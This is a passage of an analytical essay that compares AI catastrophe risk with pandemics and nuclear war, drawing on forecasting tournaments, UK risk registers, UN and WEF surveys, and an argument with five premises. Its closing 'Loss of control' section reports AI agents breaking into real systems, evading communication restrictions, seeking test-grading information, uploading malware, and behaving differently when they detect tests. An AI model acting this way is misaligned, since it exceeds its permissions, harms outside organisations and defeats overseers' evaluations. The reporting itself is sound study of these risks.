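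Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other forecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the highest scores. The organisers hoped that people who were good at this would also be good at forecasting the distant future, but there is little evidence yet either way.

They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its discussion thread, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the Institute.

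| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards, because their funders feared that an open discussion could spread dangerous ideas. Superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and engineered ones 0.8%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, with pathogens in between.

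The specialists' median estimate for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear war and almost six times theirs for AI. Their median for extinction was seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. The groups evidently disagreed about unprecedented events in general, not only about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar observation.

The ranking also depends on how severe an outcome has to be to count. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The 2023 statement was about extinction, so their estimates support its focus on AI, though they thought extinction from AI was unlikely.

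The specialists' figures are harder to compare because different people judged each risk. Only about 30 AI experts rated AI, and people often enter a field like this because they are already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a grave danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows whether they are as skilled at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

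### Whether debate narrowed the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The format may partly explain this. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for written replies, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

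The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they searched together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would narrow the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point.

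The two sides therefore did not disagree mainly about the next few years. If both expect to still disagree after seeing the same events through 2030, a government that waits for them to agree could wait a very long time.

Expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive partly explain the difference. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do.

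### The newest forecasts

AI has since advanced faster than the superforecasters expected. In 2022 they gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, and AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting their low estimates of extinction risk from AI over the specialists' estimates, though it doesn't show that the low estimates were wrong.

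In June 2025 the Institute launched a panel that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is long for a survey but far less than four months of debate. Because the surveys are repeated, researchers can check short-term forecasts within a year or two and see how opinion shifts as AI improves.

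By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. When the survey opened that April, AI could reach that success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. Tests of this kind measure what AI can do, so they can show that a dangerous ability is getting closer, but not how likely an AI system is to use it to cause a catastrophe or how likely people are to fail to stop it.

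The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest catastrophe estimates, from the panel's survey of May and June 2026. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but this time the experts answered under different assumptions about how far AI would advance by 2030. With slow progress, AI remains an assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

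| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Calculating a single figure requires estimating how likely each kind of progress is. With a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If those odds were reversed, it would be 8%.

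Even the rapid-progress figure is slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022. That is surprising after four years of fast progress, but the two groups contained different people, and the earlier one was small and probably more worried than most. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. A two-thirds share would put AI at or near the top of any list of global dangers, and 30% would still be a large part of the total.

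The experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters were more worried this time, with a median estimate of 70% compared with the experts' 62%. The public's median was 35%. The forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, which are the kind of emergency that national registers exist to cover.

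A survey's estimate of risk can depend heavily on how severe an outcome it asks about. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of causing "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if nothing changed. That is at least ten times the panel's figure for the same year, even with rapid progress. But the panel's figure was for the deaths of some 800 million people, while the survey's catastrophes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

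Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a track record, is at the other extreme. In March 2026 its users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects over the next century at one in six, or about 17%, of which AI contributed ten percentage points. AI is the largest single source of risk in both estimates.

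### The assessment Congress ordered

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress called for expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The resulting RAND assessment, by Willis and colleagues, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

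Willis and colleagues reviewed published research on each danger and considered its likelihood, its consequences, how the risk might change over the next decade and how much uncertainty remained. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to do so. Human activity drives most of that growth, since people do little to raise the likelihood of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption.

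Willis and colleagues could be most precise about natural dangers, because astronomers can count and track asteroids and geologists can date past eruptions. For AI, they found great uncertainty about the pace of the technology and the ways it might cause harm, and they did not settle on a single probability. A government therefore can't use their assessment to determine whether AI, a pandemic or nuclear war is the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

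### Whether the AI figures are usable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as with pandemics, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Extinction from AI has no agreed set of similar events and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

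They also argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting very rare events. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first forecaster thought a catastrophe was a hundred times more likely. A good record on ordinary questions therefore can't show which forecaster to believe.

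The tournament's organisers had themselves warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Their colleagues later found another reason for doubt when they surveyed the public about extinction. The median answer was 5% when people gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rarer events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the difference is so large that even a much weaker effect would matter.

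Forecasters can also miss some risks. Samotsvety (2024), a group of highly rated forecasters, tried to list every likely cause of a global catastrophe, and gave one of their highest probabilities to causes they had not thought of.

These are strong reasons not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, and not to rank AI above or below nuclear war because of a few percentage points, but they are weaker reasons to ignore the figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that no objective probability is available, but argues that the views of knowledgeable people should still influence priorities. A government that refuses to use any estimate must still decide how much to spend on the risk, and its decision will reflect someone's unstated guess.

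A wide range of estimates can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a programme for monitoring advanced AI is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe this century is above 0.01%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said 0.12% and the concerned group said 20%, so both should support it. But if a worldwide halt to AI development is worthwhile only when the chance is above 5%, the two groups would reach opposite conclusions, and the forecasts can't show which is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines what probability of disaster a planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

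Some evidence suggests that people who disagree about the odds can agree on what to do. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the different dangers, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Narayanan and Kapoor give broadly similar advice, favouring policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible.

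Nuclear war is also a difficult case for their objection. American officials judge that risk without a known frequency and mostly without a formal estimate, and few people would drop it from the list of priorities for that reason. AI is somewhat different. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so the doubt is mainly about whether anyone will use one, whereas people also disagree about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe at all. That makes any probability for AI less reliable, but governments prepared for nuclear war for decades without agreeing on its probability either.

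## Scoring the harm and ranking the risks

To rank risks, officials need to know how likely each event is and how bad it would be. The British government scores harm on a fixed scale, which suits floods and rail crashes better than dangers that could kill millions of people. The United Nations and the World Economic Forum instead ask people to rate each risk in a survey.

### Seven kinds of harm

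For each risk in the British register, officials take the reasonable worst-case scenario and score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5, according to scope, scale and duration. Harm to human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness and the number of people who would need evacuation or shelter. Disruption to essential services includes disruption to hospitals, schools, food, water and banking. The other five are economic damage, environmental damage, changes in public behaviour (including outrage), strain on the police and armed forces, and international effects such as damage to Britain's foreign relations. Officials then combine the seven scores into a single impact score from 1 to 5.

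The UK government published sample thresholds for the five levels in its 2023 register and kept them in 2025. They appear to apply in the 2026 edition too, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" cyber attack as one with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The UK Health Security Agency uses the same cost thresholds in its own register, but its death thresholds are five times as high.

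| Impact score | Deaths, national register | Deaths, health register | Economic cost, both registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 0–40 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 41–200 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 1,001–5,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 | Tens of billions or more |

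An outbreak that killed 3,000 people would therefore score 5 for deaths in the national register and 4 in the health register. The UK Health Security Agency acknowledges that some identical scenarios have slightly different impact scores in the two registers.

The published method for the national register gives no formula for combining the seven scores. A disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would get about 1.6 overall if the scores were averaged, but 5 if only the highest counted. The Health Security Agency uses an average. The guide to the 2026 national register describes its impact score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests something closer to the highest score.

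Impact scores can also change greatly when officials reassess a risk. In the UK government's 2025 register, a failure of the water supply had an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. In 2026 officials raised it to 5, the highest, because further analysis had shown that essential services would suffer much more than officials had expected. Britain has run water systems for well over a century. If the score for such a familiar risk can change that much in one revision, a first score for an AI emergency would deserve a very low confidence rating.

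### The open-ended top level

The thresholds for deaths rise fivefold at each step, but the top level has no upper limit. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* describes a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% go to hospital and 2.5% die. The disease could kill up to 840,000 people in the UK if neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour slowed it. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths, although the pandemic could kill about 840 times as many.

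The scale stops at level 5, so the pandemic scenario, the death of everyone in Britain and human extinction all score 5. If officials had kept multiplying by five, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, and these three would be at levels 9, 11 and 14.

The British scale therefore can't express the central claim of the 2023 statement. An official who thought AI could kill everyone and a colleague who thought it could kill 2,000 people at most would both give it a 5 for deaths.

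### Positions on the matrix

In the UK government's 2026 matrix, a pandemic has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. Failure of the water supply has the same scores, but its impact score comes from its effect on essential services, and a pandemic would presumably kill far more people. Nuclear miscalculation has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4.

The 2023 and 2025 registers put nuclear miscalculation at likelihood 4 (5–25%), but officials have since lowered it to the 1–5% band. That is surprising, because the 2026 guide also warns that the country is entering a period of global competition and instability. The guide does not mention the reduction in its account of the new edition's main changes. The reduction might be tiny, since a move from 5.1% to 4.9% would cross the boundary.

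The impact score of 4 leaves out most of the harm, because officials mainly count effects within Britain. In the UK government's scenario, the region where the nuclear war happens suffers enormous casualties and then famine, while Britain faces much higher food prices, more migration and the cost of long-term humanitarian aid. Counting deaths worldwide would give a score of 5, so the matrix is not evidence that a pandemic would be worse for the world than a nuclear war.

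Officials also combine some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plot the average score of each group. A group of two attacks with impacts of 5 and 1 would appear at 3, which is inaccurate for both.

AI is not on the matrix, but the 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of where extinction from AI would go. The AI specialists' median forecast was a 3% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 0.195% and 0.024% in any five-year period. Both fall in the lowest likelihood band, the first only just. Extinction from AI would therefore score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, three columns away from the pandemic.

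The risks compare differently when measured by expected deaths, which are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Britain has about 69 million people, so the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI gives about 135,000 expected British deaths over five years, and the superforecasters' estimate gives about 17,000. A pandemic with a 5–25% chance of killing 840,000 people gives between 42,000 and 210,000. On the specialists' estimate, extinction from AI is about as large a risk to British lives as the pandemic, even though the matrix would show it as far less likely and no more harmful. On the superforecasters' estimate, it is a smaller risk than the pandemic but still much larger than an event certain to kill 1,000 people.

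These sums are crude, because the danger from AI would vary between five-year periods depending on how capable the technology had become, and because the forecasts may be badly wrong. But the sums show how much information is lost when officials turn a probability and a death toll into two scores out of five.

### How a matrix can get the order wrong

Suppose a plague has a 4% chance of killing 1 million people and a dam failure has a 6% chance of killing 2,000. Both events reach the top impact level, but the plague falls in likelihood band 3 and the dam failure in band 4, so the matrix ranks the dam failure higher. Yet the plague's expected death toll is 40,000, more than 300 times the dam failure's 120.

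Adding more levels at the top would fix this example, but matrices have deeper problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and even a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

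This happens even below the top level in the British bands. The square for likelihood 3 and impact 3 includes everything from a 1% chance of 41 deaths to a 5% chance of 200, so expected deaths range from 0.41 to 10, a 24-fold difference. The matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 1.1% chance of 50 deaths (0.55 expected) and a 0.9% chance of 200 deaths (1.8 expected) both have an impact score of 3, but the first falls in likelihood band 3 and the second in band 2.

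The UK government scores risks on logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the harm by about five. This avoids the common mistake of using equal steps, where a score of 4 means only twice as much harm as a score of 2. Because the scales are logarithmic, adding a risk's two scores gives a rough guide to its expected deaths, with each extra point multiplying them by about five. A risk scored 4 for both likelihood and impact has roughly 25 times the expected deaths of one scored 3 for both. This stops working at impact 5, because that score covers any harm above a threshold, however large.

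Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more harmful hazards are also less likely, because decisions that rely on it can be worse than random ones. The correct order of two such hazards depends on exactly how much deadlier and how much less likely one is than the other, and wide bands hide both amounts.

The more severe outcomes of a catastrophic risk are often less likely. Mild pandemics are more common than severe ones, and most forecasters think an AI accident that kills a few dozen people is far more likely than extinction. This makes a risk matrix a poor tool for deciding whether to rank extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

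### The case for the register as a planning tool

The register's defenders can reply that it was never meant for that decision. The government describes the matrix as a way to compare risks and "inform contingency planning". A hospital manager planning for a pandemic needs to know how many patients might arrive and for how long. The pandemic's rank relative to a power cut matters little to the manager, because the hospital needs a plan for both.

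The open-ended top level also makes sense for emergency planning. An event that killed more than 1,000 people would overwhelm local services almost anywhere in Britain. Local planners would need national help whether 2,000 or 200,000 people died, so a more precise ranking would change little in their plans.

This is a good defence of the register as a guide to emergency response, but officials also recommend wider uses. According to the 2026 guide, its consistent method lets businesses and emergency planners compare threats "accurately" and decide which actions to take first. The Health Security Agency goes further, offering its impact scores as a guide to "resource allocation for mitigation and response efforts" and listing research funders among its intended readers. But the Agency adds that managing a risk involves ethical, economic and political questions that its assessment leaves aside.

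Cox concluded that nobody can allocate resources effectively using only a matrix's categories. A finance minister would also need a cost-benefit analysis to estimate what each measure would cost and how much it would reduce the risk.

The defence is also weaker for extinction than for other dangers. Good planning saves lives and speeds up recovery after a flood, but extinction would leave nobody to help, so all the useful work has to come beforehand. Such a risk was always likely to get too little attention in a tool for planning responses, so a low position on the matrix, or no position at all, is not a reason to spend little on prevention.

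### Ranking by survey

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents can consider the whole world and don't need a detailed scenario. The first United Nations Global Risk Report uses answers from February to May 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI. The UN promised a second report by December 2026, to track how perceptions have changed since then.

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. It discarded most of the others because the respondents had left too many questions unanswered. Risk experts and academics made up 39% of the final sample and civil society groups 35%. The rest came mainly from businesses, UN bodies and governments.

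Respondents rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and again on how severe the effects would be if it happened. The United Nations multiplied the two ratings to get an "importance" score out of 49. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2. A new pandemic came 12th with 32.1, weapons of mass destruction 16th with 31.1, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th with 31.0.

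The ranks make the differences between risks look larger than they are. The nine risks ranked 11th to 19th score within 1.5 points of one another. If a risk had the same rating on both seven-point scales, a score of 32.1 would mean about 5.67 on each and a score of 31.0 about 5.57. The five places between a pandemic and AI therefore amount to about a tenth of a point on each scale.

The UN's ranking doesn't include margins of error. If individual importance scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error of an average from 1,111 people is 10/√1,111, or about 0.3, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points either way. The 0.1-point difference between AI and weapons of mass destruction would then be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The 1.1-point difference between AI and a pandemic would probably be real, though still small.

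That margin covers only chance variation, and the choice of respondents matters too. Europe and North America supplied 46% of respondents. Central, Southern, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia together supplied 15%, although more than half of humanity lives there. AI was among the top ten risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, but in no other region. A sample closer to the world's population might have ranked AI higher, but only 161 people answered from those two regions, so their rankings are uncertain.

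Multiplying likelihood by severity also gives rare but extreme dangers low scores, because the worst imaginable outcome counts for only seven times as much as no impact at all. If someone thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely but would kill everyone, they would rate its likelihood 1 and its severity 7, for an importance of 7 out of 49. Someone who thinks pollution is likely (6) and fairly severe (5) would give it 30. This may partly explain why "space-based event", the entry that includes asteroid impacts, came last with 23.4.

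Although respondents ranked AI 17th for importance, more of them expected it to cause serious harm in the next one to seven years than any other risk. Respondents estimated when each risk would have a significant negative effect on a large portion of humanity, and 42% chose that period for AI, just above the 41% for a new pandemic.

The question about which five risks most deserved international action came closest to the 2023 statement's request for a "global priority." The answers would help in judging that request, but the UN based its published ranking on the importance scores instead.

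### Adding preparedness

A large danger that institutions already manage well may need less new effort than a smaller one they neglect. The UN therefore asked how well multilateral institutions could identify each risk, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. Respondents again answered from 1 to 7, and the average of the three ratings is the preparedness score. The UN used these scores, together with importance, to pick its 11 "global vulnerabilities".

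| Risk | Importance | Identify | Reduce | Limit damage | Preparedness | Among the 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | No |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Growth of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups | 30.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | No |
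| Technology-driven concentration of power | 30.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | Yes |

Taking preparedness into account changes the list a good deal. Inaction on climate change drops out because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. Cybersecurity breakdown, AI, and technology-driven concentration of power join the list despite ranking between 14th and 19th for importance.

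The UN gives no numerical cut-off for a global vulnerability. It plots the risks on a chart and shades the area where importance is high and preparedness is low. The two scores alone can't explain which risks are on the list of vulnerabilities, so some further judgement seems to have played a part. Non-state actors and technology-driven concentration of power have the same importance score, and respondents thought institutions were less prepared for non-state actors, yet only concentration of power is on the list.

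The list includes AI but not weapons of mass destruction, which is also weak evidence that AI is the more neglected danger. The two differ by only 0.1 points in both importance and preparedness. The preparedness scores are less certain than the importance scores because each respondent rated only five randomly assigned risks, so each risk received at most about 1,111 × 5/28, or 198, ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, another invented figure, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points either way, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance.

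The way the UN calculates preparedness also raises the score for weapons of mass destruction relative to AI. Respondents thought institutions were fairly good at identifying the danger from these weapons (4.8) but poor at limiting the damage (3.8). Spotting a nuclear crisis early is useful only if someone can act on it. Without the identification rating, the average would be 3.95 for weapons of mass destruction and 4.05 for AI, which reverses their order.

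The UN scores suggest that respondents saw pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and AI as similar dangers. The three scored within 1.1 points of one another for importance and within 0.1 for preparedness. This gives some support for grouping AI with the other two, but not for ranking the group above other risks, because 11 other risks scored higher than all three and the survey had no question about extinction.

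### Two years or ten

The World Economic Forum collected its latest answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025, more than a year after the UN did. It used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses it received, and 1,105 people answered the questions behind its main ranking. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, first over two years and then over ten. The Forum told them to consider the effect on people, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, and ranked the risks by their average score.

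According to a digest by Atelier Horizons, AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Only extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation ranked above it over ten years. The rise suggests that respondents expected AI to become much more dangerous relative to other risks. Its average score need not have changed hugely, since many risks may have had similar scores, as they did in the UN survey.

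The time horizon therefore strongly affects where AI ranks. British officials look two or five years ahead, which is sensible when the aim is to have enough hospital beds or sandbags. Negotiating a treaty or setting up an international inspectorate can take much longer than two years, so the ten-year ranking is more relevant to those decisions.

The Forum's question is less clear than the UN's because it doesn't ask separately about likelihood. Someone who thinks an AI disaster would be terrible but improbable could answer 7, for the size of the disaster, or 2, after allowing for the low chance that it happens. The average mixes both kinds of answer. AI also ranked much higher in the Forum's ten-year ranking than in the UN's, and it is hard to say why, because the Forum gave AI its own entry, asked different people a different question, and ran its survey after another year of rapid progress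 in the technology.

### What the surveys measure

Both surveys measure perceptions, as their organisers acknowledge. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the World Economic Forum, writes in the preface to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) that the report "does not offer predictions". The UN argues that perceptions are worth measuring because they influence which risks institutions tackle and which policies people support. Respondents to its survey named "incorrect prioritisation of risks" 871 times as a barrier to better risk management, the fourth most common answer.

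These results could help a diplomat who wants a treaty on AI. They indicate that concern about AI extends well beyond the computer scientists who signed the 2023 statement and is stronger in some regions than others. They also suggest that an appeal based on the next ten years would be more persuasive than one based on the next two.

The surveys are much weaker evidence about the dangers themselves. Respondents had to rate about 30 risks, from debt crises to solar storms, and few people can know much about more than a handful of them. Their answers probably depend heavily on recent news and their colleagues' worries. AI could rise in the rankings after a year of alarming headlines even if the technology had become safer, or fall because people had grown used to it.

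The UN survey is a limited guide even to political support, because only 83 of its 1,111 respondents answered as official representatives of member states, whose governments would have to sign and pay for a treaty.

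## The argument for placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

A high rank in a survey doesn't show that a danger is real, and the 2023 statement gave no reasons for placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its supporters have given plenty elsewhere, and most of them fit into an argument with five premises:

1. AI could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war.
2. The chance of this, within a period that today's policies can affect, is not negligible.
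3. Existing institutions and market incentives will not deal with the danger.
4. Action now can reduce it.
5. No country can reduce it enough alone.

The conclusion is that AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People already reason this way about pandemics. A new virus that can kill millions appears every few decades. Companies earn little by preparing for one, vaccines and surveillance are effective, and infected travellers carry the virus across borders. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for pandemics but not for AI has to explain which premise is false for AI.

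### What the word "extinction" adds

The argument does not depend on AI being able to cause human extinction. It would hold even if the worst disaster AI could cause killed 1% of humanity. That is about 80 million people, several times as many as COVID-19 killed.

The stronger claim is that AI could kill everyone. Governments rewrote their pandemic plans after COVID-19, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. A 0.1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity both come to 8 million expected deaths, so they are equally bad if only people alive today count. The extinction risk is far worse if future people count too, though how much worse depends on disputed moral views.

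The stronger claim, that AI could cause human extinction, is also harder to defend. A collapsed power grid or a nuclear exchange would leave survivors in many places, so extinction would require something that keeps killing, such as a series of engineered diseases or an AI system that works against the survivors. Showing that this is far-fetched would rebut the literal wording of the 2023 statement but not the five premises.

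### Biological and cyber attacks

If someone used AI to engineer and release a contagious virus, the result would be a pandemic, so the possible scale of the harm is not in doubt. People disagree about how much AI would help the attacker.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still hinders novices.

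*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out for themselves what to do. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters.

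Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

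AI gives novices much more help with work they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together the two studies suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was still the main obstacle for novices. However, the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it did not test trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

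Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber attacks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But to do as much harm as a severe pandemic, an attack would have to cut off something essential, such as electricity, across many countries for weeks, and no cyber attack has come close to that.

Defenders can use the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubt the probability estimates, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that automated programs have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became standard defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, because many are poorly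 defended. There is therefore strong evidence that people use AI for cyber attacks, but weak evidence that such attacks could reach the scale in the first premise. For biological attacks, the evidence of AI use is weak and the evidence that they could reach that scale is strong.

### Loss of control

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker only if it had the necessary abilities, acted against its developer's wishes and kept people from stopping it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked these abilities. But models had become better at working on their own and more often distinguished tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could hide a dangerous ability.

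The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face while looking for information on how a test would grade them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions, or tried to upload malicious software to a public code library.

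The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on a hacking exercise. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

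Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. That suggests such events are rare, although most of those records probably came from settings where a model could not reach an outside system.

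These incidents show that AI agents sometimes break into real systems while pursuing a goal. They don't show an AI system trying to take power or resisting a determined effort to shut it down, and the harm was tiny compared with that of a pandemic.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The company also said it might be wrong, because models might recognise tests more often than it believed and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grew.

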